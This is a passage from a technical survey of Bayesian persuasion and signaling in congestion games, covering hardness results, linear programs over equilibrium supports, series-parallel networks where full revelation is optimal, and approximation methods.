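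For one fixed assignment of players to resources, however, a linear program finds the best belief that makes the assignment an equilibrium, because the equilibrium conditions and the expected cost are both linear in the belief. One could solve such a program for every assignment and keep the best result, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's method, but 50 players and three resources allow about 7 × 10²³ assignments.

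The algorithm therefore groups equilibria by what Zhou and colleagues call a signature. A signature lists the number of players on each resource and, for every ordered pair of resources r and r′, whether a player on r would do better by moving to r′. With 50 players and three resources, there are 1,326 ways to divide the players and 64 possible patterns for the six ordered pairs, so at most 84,864 signatures.

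For each signature, the algorithm checks whether it can assign every player to a resource so that none of her other options would cost her less. Each resource must receive exactly the number of players that the signature gives. This is a matching problem, which standard flow algorithms solve quickly. If an assignment exists, a linear program finds the best belief for that signature. The signature with the lowest value gives the planner both a belief and an equilibrium.

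The pattern of preferences matters only when players have different options. In a symmetric game, the number of players on each resource determines whether anyone wants to move.

The method relies on the optimistic convention, because taking the lowest value selects the best equilibrium. A pessimistic planner would have to find the worst equilibrium at each belief and then the belief at which that equilibrium has the lowest value, which these programs don't do. The method also quickly becomes impractical as resources are added, since ten resources have 90 ordered pairs and therefore more than 10²⁷ patterns.

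### Private signals with few resources

For private signals, the obedience program has a variable for every list of recommendations. Zhou and colleagues replace these with far fewer variables. Each variable x(θ, n, i, r) is the probability, in state θ, that the planner recommends resource r to player i and that the loads on all the resources are n = (n₁, …, n_R). They call the full set of these probabilities the reduced form of the scheme, a term from auction theory, where it refers to each bidder's chance of winning.

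The reduced form contains everything a player needs to decide whether to obey. If she is on r, her cost depends on the state and on n_r, and if she moved to r′, it would depend on the state and on n_r′ + 1. She doesn't care who the other users are. The obedience condition becomes

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_n x(θ, n, i, r)·[c_r,θ(n_r) − c_r′,θ(n_r′ + 1)] ≤ 0

for every player i and all her options r and r′. The social cost is also linear in x.

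The planner still needs to know which sets of numbers correspond to a real scheme. Three conditions are obviously necessary. A player never receives a recommendation outside her options, and for each player and state the probabilities add up to 1. The third condition is

Σⱼ x(θ, n, j, r) = n_r·Σ_r′ x(θ, n, i, r′) for every player i.

The sum on the right is the probability that the loads are n, which must be the same whichever player we compute it from. The left side adds up, over all players, the probability that the player is on r and the loads are n. Exactly n_r players are on r when the loads are n, so the left side must equal n_r times the probability on the right.

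Zhou and colleagues prove that these conditions are also sufficient by giving a procedure that turns any numbers satisfying them back into recommendations. The planner first draws the loads n with the right probability. The reduced form then gives each player's chance of being on each resource. Suppose three drivers must cover three areas, one driver in each, and their chances are as follows.

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
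|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Driver 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Driver 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The planner looks for a complete assignment that uses only positive entries, such as driver 1 to A, driver 2 to C and driver 3 to B. It gives this assignment the largest probability that the entries allow, here 1/2, and subtracts that amount from each entry used. The remaining entries assign driver 1 to B, driver 2 to A and driver 3 to C, also with probability 1/2. If the planner instead drew each driver's area independently, the drivers would cover all three areas only a quarter of the time.

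The same steps work in general. The table of probabilities is a fractional flow from players to resources. Because every player counts as one unit and every load is a whole number, the positive entries always contain a complete assignment. Each subtraction sets at least one entry to zero, so the procedure ends after a modest number of rounds. With two resources, it becomes a sampling method that Yves Tillé published in 1996.

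For 50 drivers on two parallel roads, the reduced form has 5,100 variables per state instead of more than a quadrillion. If the drivers are interchangeable, the planner needs only the probabilities of the 51 possible loads, because it can assign drivers at random.

The method's running time is polynomial for any fixed number of areas, but the number of possible loads grows roughly as N to the power R − 1. Fifty drivers can divide themselves among ten areas in about 12.6 billion ways, so the method is already impractical for a city with ten areas.

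### Public signals with many resources

Zhou and colleagues then show that the restriction to few resources is necessary, at least for public signals. Multiple equilibria complicate hardness proofs as well as algorithms, because finding a good scheme might be hard when players reach the best equilibrium but easy when they reach another.

To exclude this possibility, they compare the cost of the algorithm's scheme at its best equilibrium with the cost of an optimal scheme at its worst equilibrium, which is the comparison most favorable to the algorithm. They call the problem equilibrium-obliviously hard to approximate within α if coming within a factor α is NP-hard even under this comparison. They prove this hardness for α = 1 + 1/(5N), even when all players have the same options.

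The proof starts from a graph in which each node is both a resource and a possible state, and all states are equally likely. In each state, the resource at that node is good and costs each user 1 − 1/n² when n players use it, so a lone user has a cost of 0 and two users have a cost of 3/4 each. The resources at neighbouring nodes cost 3, and those at all other nodes cost 1. A separate backup resource always costs 1.

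It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where nearly all nodes can be coloured with a few colours, with no two neighbours alike, from graphs where every set of mutually unconnected nodes is tiny. Zhou and colleagues set the number of players equal to the number of nodes of each colour.

If such a colouring exists, the planner can announce the colour of the state. The players then know that the good resource is one of N nodes, no two of which are neighbours, so none of them has a cost of 3. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses a different one of these nodes. The player who finds the good resource has a cost of 0 and the others each have a cost of 1, for a total of N − 1. The few uncoloured nodes add a small amount to the average.

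In a graph whose independent sets (sets of nodes with no edges between them) are all tiny, no public signal does as well. A player uses a node's resource only if that node is more likely to be the state than all its neighbours combined, since otherwise the risk of a cost of 3 is too high. Two neighbours can't both meet this condition, so players use only the resources of a small independent set, apart from the backup. Whether all of them share those resources or some prefer the backup, the expected total cost is at least N − 3/4, apart from a small error. These bounds hold at every equilibrium, so no rule for selecting equilibria could help the algorithm.

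The theorem excludes an FPTAS unless P = NP, because an FPTAS could reach an error of 1/(5N) in polynomial time. It does not exclude a PTAS. With 100 players, the theorem shows only that coming within 0.2% of the optimum is hard, so an algorithm with a guarantee of 1% would not contradict it. The factor is small because information can lower the total cost only slightly in this construction. The total cost is between N − 1 and N under every scheme, so revealing nothing is already within a factor N/(N − 1) of the optimum. The proof also does not cover affine costs, because it uses the cost 1 − 1/n², which levels off as users join.

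### The conjecture on correlated equilibria

Zhou and colleagues leave open whether computing the best private signals is hard when there are many resources. The question is open even with a single state, where the planner has no information to reveal and can only coordinate the players. The best obedient scheme is then the correlated equilibrium with the lowest social cost, which Zhou and colleagues conjecture is NP-hard to compute in symmetric singleton congestion games. Jiang and Leyton-Brown had listed the complexity of this problem as unknown in 2011.

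If the conjecture is true, finding the best correlated equilibrium in these games would be hard, even though polynomial-time algorithms can find the best pure Nash equilibrium and the best coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium lies between these two concepts. Every Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently, is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, which players need only agree to follow before they see their recommendations. Zhou and colleagues know of no other class of games with this pattern.

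The optimal scheme in a hard game would have to randomise, because a recommendation that never varies is a pure Nash equilibrium. Randomising can help in these games. Suppose that in the earlier network of two short roads and a long one that always takes 25 minutes, a short road takes 130 minutes if all three drivers use it. The best pure equilibrium still has a total of 50 minutes. Now suppose a service puts one driver on each road on 90% of days. On the other days it puts two drivers on the same short road, chosen at random, and the third on the long road. If the driver on the long road switched to either short road, she would expect to take 0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 130 + 0.05 × 10 = 25 minutes, which is no better than staying, so she obeys. The others have no reason to switch either, and the average total falls to 47 minutes.

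Earlier hardness proofs for optimal correlated equilibria used games in which the best scheme is a pure equilibrium that is hard to find. These proofs don't apply to singleton games, because the best pure equilibrium in those games is easy to find.

The evidence for the conjecture comes from the dual program, which here has a variable for every obedience constraint. The separation oracle must find the loads with the lowest corrected cost, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for general values of the dual variables, even when every resource costs n/N. For coarse correlated equilibria, the dual variables depend only on the resource to which a player might switch, so the corrected cost has one term per resource. With obedience constraints, they also depend on the resource the player would leave, so the corrected cost has terms that each involve the loads on two resources.

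The planner's problem could be easy even if the oracle's is hard, because an algorithm might avoid the dual or never reach the prices at which the oracle is hard. Jiang and Leyton-Brown explain why the standard theorem relating separation to optimisation doesn't rule this out. It shows that separation is as easy as optimising every linear objective over the same constraints, but the planner has only one objective. Optimising the others would correspond to loosening or tightening the obedience constraints by arbitrary amounts. The theorem also allows the oracle to rule out prices without naming a violated constraint.

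The proof of the oracle's hardness also has a weakness, because its hard instances set some multipliers on obedience constraints to −1/4. These multipliers cannot be negative, since they penalise recommendations that players would rather disobey. The negative values raise the objective when neighbouring nodes of a graph are used together, so the minimum gives the size of the largest set of unconnected nodes. With +1/4 instead, the objective becomes convex and the argument fails. The oracle may still be hard for non-negative multipliers, but the proof doesn't show it, so the evidence for the conjecture is weaker than Zhou and colleagues suggest.

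As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The closest recent result is in *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), which shows that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium in games where each player chooses a point in a polytope is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. That result concerns finding any correlated equilibrium, which is easy in singleton games because a pure equilibrium suffices.

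### Receivers who do not affect one another

Most algorithmic work on persuading several people assumes that nobody's payoff depends on what the others do. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) study receivers who each choose between two actions, such as whether to buy a product. If the planner's objective is a sum over receivers and signals are private, the problem splits into a separate one for each receiver. They also give good approximations for some other objectives. Public signals are much harder to optimize because all receivers form the same belief. Even when the objective is a sum, it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the best public scheme.

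This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' algorithm for public signals, which handles players who affect one another. In their model, a resource has the same cost for everyone who uses it, so players differ only in which resources they can choose. With three resources, there are at most seven different sets of options. Dughmi and Xu's receivers can all have different payoffs, and a belief that persuades one may dissuade another.

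Xu shows that optimal public persuasion is easier to compute if receivers who are nearly indifferent do what the planner wants. The algorithm tries only beliefs that are averages of K beliefs, each of which puts probability 1 on a single state. Here K = 2·ln(2/ε)/ε², and ε is the permitted degree of disobedience. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed ε, but the number of beliefs to try can grow as the number of states to the power K, and K is about 600 for ε = 0.1.

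When receivers affect one another, the planner has to coordinate them as well as persuade them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (2024) makes the problem manageable by assuming that the receivers fall into a few types. In *Persuading Stable Matching*, Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025) find that the same assumption helps a planner who matches two groups, such as passengers and drivers. With few types, they can compute the best public and private policies in polynomial time, but with many types, private persuasion is NP-hard even when there are few states.

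*Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) again considers receivers who don't affect one another, and studies communication that falls between fully public and fully private. A supplier sends messages to managers, and each supervisor also sees the messages her subordinates receive. If every manager has at most one direct supervisor, the hierarchy is a forest, which is a collection of trees.

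In one of Zabarnyi's examples, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and the supplier succeeds if at least two of three managers buy it. The first manager buys if she believes the product is good with probability at least 1/2, and the other two need at least 2/3. With private messages, the supplier always succeeds. The first manager receives no message and buys. The other two both receive an encouraging message if the product is good, but only one of them, chosen at random, receives it if the product is bad. An encouraged manager believes the product is good with probability exactly 2/3 and buys. If the first manager can read the others' messages, she learns that the product is bad when only one of them is encouraged, and the best policy succeeds with probability 5/6. In a chain, where the second manager also sees the third one's messages, the best policy succeeds with probability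 3/4.

With two states, Zabarnyi gives polynomial-time algorithms for forests when the supplier's payoff depends only on how many receivers buy, or is a sum over those who do. If the payoff grows faster as more receivers buy, the problem is tractable with private messages but has no FPTAS in a forest unless P = NP, even if every tree is a chain of three people. If a receiver can have two supervisors who don't see each other's messages, there is no FPTAS even for payoffs that depend only on the number of buyers.

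## Networks whose best public signals can be computed, 2022

The algorithms of Zhou and colleagues become impractical at about ten resources, but a city has thousands of roads. Griesbach and colleagues (2022) return to a continuum of drivers and look for road networks on which a planner can compute the best public scheme. Costs are affine and the state changes only their constant terms, as in the games for which Bhaskar and colleagues proved that full revelation is hard to improve on.

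In state θ, edge e with traffic x takes time aₑ·x + bₑ(θ), with aₑ above zero. This model covers roadworks that add ten minutes at any level of traffic, but not a closed lane, which makes the road more sensitive to traffic and so changes aₑ. Drivers with belief μ expect the time aₑ·x + bₑ(μ), where bₑ(μ) is the average of bₑ(θ) weighted by μ.

### Why the cost curve is made of straight pieces

Take a network with one origin s, one destination t and one unit of traffic. Suppose that we know the support A, the set of edges on the cheapest routes at equilibrium. Let π_v be the time that the cheapest route from s to node v takes. The equilibrium then solves these equations:

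π_s = 0,

π_w − π_v = aₑ·xₑ + bₑ(μ) for every edge e in A, leading from v to w,

xₑ = 0 for every other edge,

together with the condition that as much traffic leaves each node as enters it, except that one unit starts at s and ends at t. The system has as many independent equations as unknowns, and exactly one solution. The currents and voltages in a network of resistors obey equations of the same form, with aₑ as the resistance.

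The belief μ appears only in the constants bₑ(μ), which are linear in μ. As long as A remains the support, the loads xₑ and the times π_v are therefore linear in μ too. There is one unit of traffic and every driver's trip takes π_t, so the equilibrium cost C(μ) = π_t is also linear in μ.

The support remains A as long as no load becomes negative and no other edge offers a shortcut. These conditions are linear inequalities in μ, so the beliefs that lead to a given support form a polytope, which is an interval when there are two states. In the earlier example with two links and two states, C contained a parabola because the state also changed how fast costs rise with traffic.

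Griesbach and colleagues give an example with three parallel links, where x is the traffic on a link. Link 1 takes 2x + 5 in state 1 and 2x in state 2. Link 2 always takes 3. Link 3 takes 2x in state 1 and 2x + 4 in state 2. Let μ be the believed probability of state 2.

| Belief μ | Links in use | C(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 3 | 2 + 4μ |
| 1/4 to 2/5 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2/5 to 3/4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
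| 3/4 to 4/5 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 4/5 to 1 | 1 | 7 − 5μ |

The travel-time curve rises, stays flat and then falls, so it is concave and the planner should reveal everything. The trip always takes 2 when drivers know the state, but it takes 3 if the planner reveals nothing and the prior is between 1/4 and 4/5.

### Full revelation on series-parallel networks

The curve is concave on series-parallel networks, which are those that can be built from single edges by repeatedly joining two pieces end to end or side by side. Griesbach and colleagues prove that, with one origin and one destination, full revelation is the best public scheme for every prior and all cost coefficients exactly when the network is series-parallel.

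One can prove the concavity by following the construction of the network. Let L(d, b) be the equilibrium travel time when d units of traffic cross a piece of the network whose edges have the constants b. Then L is concave in d and b together, which means that if we average two situations, each with its own traffic and constants, the resulting travel time is at least the average of the original two.

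1. For a single edge, L = a·d + b, which is linear and so concave.
2. If two pieces are end to end, both carry all the traffic and their travel times add up. A sum of concave functions is concave.
3. If two pieces are side by side, the traffic divides between them. At equilibrium the pieces in use take equally long, and a piece without traffic takes at least as long. Any other division takes traffic off a piece in use and makes that piece faster. The equilibrium is therefore the division that makes the faster of the two pieces as slow as possible.
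4. Now average two situations, and average their equilibrium divisions as well. By concavity, each piece takes at least the average of its two earlier times, so the faster piece takes at least the average of the two equilibrium times. The true equilibrium of the averaged situation makes the faster piece at least as slow as this division does, so the combined network also has a concave travel time.

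The constants bₑ(μ) are linear in the belief μ, so C(μ) = L(1, b(μ)) is concave. The argument works for any number of states. It also works for roads whose travel time levels off as traffic grows, since step 1 needs only a concave cost. It fails if the state changes aₑ, because a·d is not concave in a and d together.

The theorem implies only that vaguer public information would not help. Traffic on a series-parallel network can still be inefficient. Pigou's network is series-parallel, and its total travel time in equilibrium is 4/3 of the optimum even when everybody knows the state.

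Braess's network is the simplest network that is not series-parallel. Suppose that the shortcut is free in state 1 and takes time 1 in state 2, and that both states are equally likely. If the planner reveals the state, a trip takes 2 in state 1 and 3/2 in state 2, or 7/4 on average. If the planner reveals nothing, the shortcut's expected delay is 1/2. A trip using it would take 3/2, the same as on the other routes, so at equilibrium nobody uses it and the average trip takes 3/2.

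When drivers assign probability μ to state 2, travel time is C(μ) = 2 − μ for μ ≤ 1/2 and C(μ) = 3/2 for larger μ. It falls as drivers become more pessimistic about the shortcut, until they stop using it. Because C is convex, revealing nothing is optimal at every prior.

The example extends to every other network that is not series-parallel, because each can be built from Braess's network by dividing edges in two, adding edges and extending the ends (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016, *Informational Braess' Paradox*). Giving the added edges travel times so long that nobody uses them, and splitting a divided edge's travel time between its halves, recreates the example.

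An algorithm from 1979 tests whether a network is series-parallel in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Few road networks are series-parallel, because two routes with a single cross street between them already form Braess's network. When a network is not series-parallel, full revelation is suboptimal for some travel times, but the actual roads may not have those travel times.

*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same condition on the network applies when the amount of traffic, rather than the travel times, is uncertain.

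### Lorries, steeper delays and private signals

The theorem requires all drivers to have the same origin, destination and choice of routes. Griesbach and colleagues show that it fails with two populations, even on two parallel links. In one example, half of the traffic is lorries that can use only link 1, and the other half is cars that can use either link. There are two equally likely states. In state 1, the travel time is x on link 1, where x is the traffic on that link, and 1 on link 2. In state 2, it is x + 1 on link 1 and 1/2 on link 2.

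Under full revelation, the cars join the lorries on link 1 in state 1, and every trip takes time 1. In state 2 the cars take link 2, and the social cost is again 1. If the planner reveals nothing, the cars expect a travel time of 3/4 on link 2 and at least 1 on link 1, so they take link 2 in both states. The lorries expect a travel time of 1, and the social cost is 7/8, the lowest a planner could achieve by assigning the cars to links.

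Full revelation is worse here because in state 1 it draws the cars onto link 1, where they save no time compared with link 2 and double the lorries' travel time from 1/2 to 1. When drivers believe that state 2 has probability μ, the social cost is 1 − μ/2 up to μ = 1/3 and 3/4 + μ/4 above that. This function is convex, as in the Braess example, so revealing nothing is the best public scheme for every prior.

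The theorem also fails if travel times curve upward. Suppose that two parallel links each take x², where x is the share of drivers using the link, and that one of them, equally likely to be either, has an extra delay of 1. If drivers know which link is delayed, they all take the other one, and their trips take 1. If they don't know, they split evenly, and the average trip takes 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. With x in place of x², the average trip would take 1 in both cases. This matters in practice because the standard US Bureau of Public Roads formula makes the delay grow with the fourth power of traffic. With x⁴ in the example, the average trip would take 9/16 if drivers didn't know which link was delayed.

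Even with affine costs on a series-parallel network, private signals can do better than full revelation. On the same two links with time x, the planner can send a random three quarters of the drivers over the clear link and the rest over the delayed one. A driver told to take link 1 then expects a travel time of 7/8 on link 1 and 9/8 on link 2, so she obeys, and the social cost is 7/8 instead of 1.

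### A linear program for a list of supports

If a network is not series-parallel, the planner may have to compute a signaling scheme. Griesbach and colleagues reduce this task to finding the right equilibrium supports.

The reduction starts from the fact that a scheme needs at most one signal for each support. If two signals lead to different beliefs but the same support, the planner can merge them. The new belief is an average of the old ones, so it lies in the same polytope. C is linear there, so the expected cost doesn't change. The planner can therefore label each signal with the support it produces.

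Let q(θ, A) be the probability that the state is θ and the planner sends the signal for support A, and let q(A) be the sum of q(θ, A) over the states. After that signal, drivers assign state θ probability q(θ, A)/q(A). The expected cost is the sum of q(A)·π_t(A) over the supports, where π_t(A) is the travel time after that signal. The planner's problem is not a linear program, because the beliefs are ratios of unknowns and the objective multiplies one unknown by another.

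Both problems disappear if we multiply the equilibrium equations for each support by q(A). The new variables are X(e, A) = q(A)·xₑ(A), the load on edge e weighted by the probability of the signal, and Π(v, A) = q(A)·π_v(A), the travel time to v weighted in the same way. The planner then solves

minimise Σ_A Π(t, A)

subject to the following constraints for every support A in the list:

Π(w, A) − Π(v, A) = aₑ·X(e, A) + Σ_θ q(θ, A)·bₑ(θ) for every edge e from v to w in A,

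Π(w, A) − Π(v, A) ≤ Σ_θ q(θ, A)·bₑ(θ) and X(e, A) = 0 for every other edge,

with Π(s, A) = 0, loads X(e, A) that carry q(A) units of traffic from s to t, and no negative loads or probabilities. One more set of constraints links the supports: for each state θ, the probabilities q(θ, A) must add up to μ₀(θ).

The problem is now linear. The planner should send signal A in state θ with probability q(θ, A)/μ₀(θ). Listing supports that never occur at any belief does no harm, because the constraints force their probabilities to zero.

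For a small example of what the program can find, suppose drivers first cross Braess's network and then take one of two short roads, P or R, to the destination. There are two equally likely states. In state 1, the shortcut has no delay and P has a delay of 1/2. In state 2, the shortcut has a delay of 2 and R has a delay of 1/2. Otherwise, P and R have no delay, however many drivers use them.

If the planner fully reveals the state, every driver takes the right short road, but everyone also takes the shortcut in state 1, so the average trip takes (2 + 3/2)/2 = 7/4. If the planner reveals nothing, drivers avoid the shortcut but have to guess which short road is right, and the trip also takes 3/2 + 1/4 = 7/4.

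The cost curve has three straight pieces, with breaks at beliefs 1/4 and 1/2. The program puts weight on the beliefs 1/4 and 1. The planner always sends signal A in state 1, and in state 2 sends A a third of the time and B otherwise. After A, drivers expect a delay of 1/2 on the shortcut, which is just enough to keep them off it, so they take R, with an expected delay of 1/8. The trip takes 13/8 after A and 3/2 after B, or 19/12 on average, about 10% less than under either simple policy.

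### Listing the supports

The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of states and the length of the list, so the hard part is finding a complete list that is not too long.

With two states, Griesbach and colleagues find the supports recursively. They compute the equilibria at beliefs 0 and 1, which gives two supports, and use the linear inequalities to find the whole interval of beliefs on which each support occurs. If there is a gap between two intervals, they compute the equilibrium at a belief inside the gap, find the interval for that equilibrium's support, and repeat for any remaining gaps. Each support occurs on a single interval, so the number of equilibria to compute is roughly proportional to the number of supports.

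On m parallel links, the number of supports (sets of links that drivers use) is at most of the order of m³. At any belief, the links can be ranked by their expected time when empty. Drivers use a link only if they also use all links that rank before it, so the support is the first k links for some k, and each ranking allows m supports. The ranking changes only where two links have the same expected time when empty, which happens at most once for each pair because these times are linear in the belief. There are about m²/2 pairs, so there are at most about m²/2 rankings.

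This count isn't needed for a single population, because parallel links are series-parallel and full revelation is optimal. It is useful when several populations can use different links. The drivers on a link come from the population with the longest travel time among those allowed to use it, since a population with a longer time would switch to the link. Once we fix the order of the populations' travel times, each link belongs to one population, and each population uses the first few of its links in the ranking.

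With more than two states, the beliefs at which two links tie form a flat surface that cuts the space of beliefs in two. These surfaces divide the space into cells within which the ranking of the links stays the same. For m links and k states, the number of cells grows at most like m to the power 2(k − 1). Griesbach and colleagues conclude that a planner can find the best public scheme on parallel links in polynomial time if the numbers of states and populations are constant. These numbers appear in the exponent, however, so with 20 links, four states and three populations, the argument allows billions of combinations.

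General networks can have exponentially many supports. In *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (2018), a paper on uncertain traffic volumes, Klimm and Warode adapt a method for electrical circuits to follow the equilibrium as traffic grows, updating the equations to move from one linear piece to the next. On a network with n nodes and K breakpoints, this takes time of the order of n^2.4 + n²K, but they show that K can be exponential in the size of the network.

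Griesbach and colleagues get the same effect from beliefs, using Braess networks nested inside one another. As traffic in an ordinary Braess network grows from zero, everyone takes the shortcut at first. Beyond one unit of traffic, some drivers take the outer routes and the load on the shortcut falls, reaching zero at two units. If a smaller Braess network replaces the shortcut, it goes through all its supports twice as total traffic grows, once while its load rises and again while its load falls. Drivers use the outer routes only the second time, so the supports of the whole network differ between the two passes. Each further layer doubles the number of supports.

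With j layers, the network has 2j + 2 nodes, 4j + 1 edges and 2j + 1 routes, but 2^(j+1) supports. With 30 layers, it has 62 nodes, 61 routes and more than two billion supports.

Griesbach and colleagues add one direct road from s to t that takes no time in state 1 and takes time 1 in state 2. As drivers become more convinced of state 2, more of them leave the direct road for the nested network. Exponentially many supports can therefore arise with two states and a single road whose travel time is uncertain. The construction also requires the travel time on the innermost edge to rise very slightly with traffic. Otherwise, the nested network would take equally long over a range of traffic volumes, and a slight change in belief would move many drivers at once and skip the supports in between.

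The example shows that listing all supports can take exponential time, but the planner's problem is still easy on this network. While anyone uses the direct road, every driver's expected travel time equals that road's, which is the probability drivers assign to state 2. Once nobody uses it, travel time no longer depends on the belief. The cost curve is therefore a rising line followed by a flat one, even though the set of roads in use changes billions of times. This curve is concave, so the planner should always reveal the true state.

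### The Sioux Falls experiment

To see how many supports a more realistic network has, Griesbach and colleagues used the Sioux Falls network, a common test case in transport research with 24 nodes and 76 one-way links. They sent 100,000 units of traffic from node 1 to node 19 and took free-flow times and capacities from published data.

Griesbach and colleagues calculated travel times with a linear version of the Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which a link filled to capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one. In state 1 every link has its published free-flow time. In state 2 a share τ of the links have a random free-flow time between 1 and 15, and the rest keep the published one. They tried τ = 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with 50 random instances for each. They found the supports with the recursive procedure and computed each equilibrium with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts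 part of the traffic to the currently fastest routes.

The number of supports tended to grow with the share of uncertain links but stayed small compared with the number of links, even when the state could change the time on every link. With so few supports, the linear program for this network has at most a few thousand variables. In the plotted instance, with τ = 80%, the cost curve appears concave, so full revelation was optimal although the network is not series-parallel.

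They found an exception when they doubled the traffic, sent it from node 10 to node 20, and chose at random for each link which of the two states had the published time, giving the other a random one. When state 1 had a probability of about 0.167, sending the same signal in both states was better than revealing the state.

More traffic probably contributed to this. If roads never slowed down with traffic, all drivers would take the route with the lowest expected time. The minimum of several linear functions is always concave, so full revelation would be optimal on any network. But the origin, the destination and the random times changed along with the traffic, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

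The low counts are encouraging for a planner who wants to run the program, but they come from one network with one stream of traffic. A city has thousands of origin–destination pairs, and the bounds for several populations apply only to parallel links. The experiment also draws each link's random time independently, whereas a snowstorm slows most of a city's roads at once. With the fourth power of the original formula, C would not be piecewise linear, so the program would not apply.

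### Drivers who learn about more roads

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, drivers differ in which roads they know. Each group chooses the fastest route among the roads it knows, and nobody holds beliefs about the others. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether learning about additional roads can make a group's trips longer when the other groups learn nothing. They call this the informational Braess paradox.

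One example has 4¼ units of traffic and five roads, with x denoting the traffic on a road. A direct road takes time x. The other routes go through a midpoint, which drivers reach by road A, taking x/2, or road B, taking x + 3/4. From there they continue by road E, taking 4x/3, or road F, which always takes 2. Group 1 has 3¼ units of traffic and knows B, E and the direct road. Group 2 has one unit and knows A, F and the direct road. At equilibrium, group 2 takes A and F, group 1 splits between B–E and the direct road, and every trip takes 2½.

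Now group 1 learns about A. Its drivers who used B switch to A, which slows group 2's route, so group 2 moves to the direct road. Some of group 1's drivers then leave the direct road for A and E. In the new equilibrium every trip takes 11/4, so both groups are worse off than before. Trips would also take 11/4 if both groups knew all five roads.

This network is series-parallel, yet drivers do better when each group is unaware of some roads than when everyone knows all of them. This is consistent with the theorem of Griesbach and colleagues, which applies to public signals and drivers who all have the same information.

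Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox is impossible only on a smaller class of networks, those made of one or more linearly independent networks joined end to end. A network is linearly independent if every route has at least one edge that no other route uses. On networks outside this class, the paradox occurs for some travel times. In the example, the route A–E has no edge of its own, because A also belongs to A–F and E to B–E. Without the direct road, the network would be two pairs of parallel roads in sequence, and the paradox could not occur.

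The condition becomes the same as that of Griesbach and colleagues in the special case where all the other groups already know every road and the remaining group learns about all the roads it was missing. That group can then be worse off only if the network is not series-parallel. Afterward all drivers have the same information, as they do under full revelation.

Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, compares social cost instead of the cost to the informed group. On every network with at least two routes, social cost can rise when drivers remember more routes. In Pigou's network, for example, the social cost is 3/4 if half the drivers have forgotten the congestible road, and 1 if everyone remembers it. Trips still take 1 for the drivers who are reminded of the road, but the other drivers' trips lengthen from 1/2 to 1.

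| Result | What changes | Whose cost counts | Networks where it never does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griesbach and colleagues | Planner reveals the state to everyone, instead of using a vaguer public signal | All drivers | Series-parallel |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, general case | One group learns about more roads | That group | Linearly independent pieces, end to end |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, special case | One group learns about all roads, and the others already know them | That group | Series-parallel |
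| Alqithami | Some drivers remember more routes | All drivers | Only one route |

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that differences in what drivers know do not raise the price of anarchy, which remains 4/3 for affine costs when measured relative to the best routing that respects each group's knowledge. They note that few real road networks consist of linearly independent pieces, so a navigation service that tells only its own users about additional roads may not help even those users.

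## Approximation methods, 2015–2026

When a network has too many supports to list, solving the linear program over supports is impractical. Full revelation is still possible, and with affine costs its total cost is at most 4/3 that of the best public scheme. Other methods are designed for a smaller error, but their guarantees differ widely. *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for general games that comes within any chosen distance of the best scheme, provided that players tolerate small losses. Griesbach and colleagues come within any chosen factor on road networks where only the planner knows whether traffic will be light or heavy. Masiha and colleagues use a numerical search that handles very large sets of routes but may stop far from the optimum.

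| Method | Where it applies | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | Affine costs, public signals | Factor 4/3 | Almost none |
| Cheng and colleagues | Few players, all payoffs listed | Within ε, at approximate equilibria | Quasi-polynomial |
| Griesbach and colleagues | One origin and destination, affine costs, two levels of demand | Factor 1 + ε | Polynomial, also in 1/ε |
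| Masiha and colleagues | A leader who tunes costs | Small changes bring little improvement | Polynomial in the accuracy, if cheapest routes are easy to find |

### Beliefs made from a few draws

Suppose a city planner wants commuters to take the train, and the state of the world determines how much each of n commuters would gain by doing so. A commuter's expected gain is linear in her belief μ, and she takes the train if that gain is at least zero. The planner's payoff is a function of all the expected gains, such as the share of commuters on the train. With many states, the planner cannot search every belief.

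Cheng and colleagues search only the kind of belief that Xu's algorithm uses, an average of s beliefs that each put probability 1 on a single state, with repeated states allowed. Searching only these beliefs is enough.

1. Take any signal in the best scheme, and let μ be the belief it induces. Draw s states at random with the probabilities in μ, and treat their frequencies as a new belief.
2. The new beliefs average to μ. The planner can therefore replace the signal with several finer ones, one for each possible result of the draw, without violating Bayes' rule.
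3. If gains lie between −1 and 1 and s is at least 2·ln(2/α)/δ², each commuter's expected gain changes by more than δ with probability at most α.
4. The planner loses a little from the many small changes and a little from the rare large ones.

Two properties of the planner's payoff limit these losses. The payoff is c-Lipschitz if changing every expected gain by at most δ changes the payoff by at most cδ. It is β-stable if it falls by at most αβ on average when each commuter has a large error with probability at most α, no matter how the errors are correlated. If both properties hold, the total loss is at most αβ + cδ.

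The share of commuters on the train is 1-stable, because errors that hit each commuter with probability α change at most a share α of the decisions on average. It is not Lipschitz, because a tiny change in belief may change an indifferent commuter's decision. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a commuter as persuaded by their scheme if she expects to lose at most δ by taking the train, but apply a stricter test to the optimum. With α = δ = 0.1, 600 draws are then enough for any number of commuters and states.

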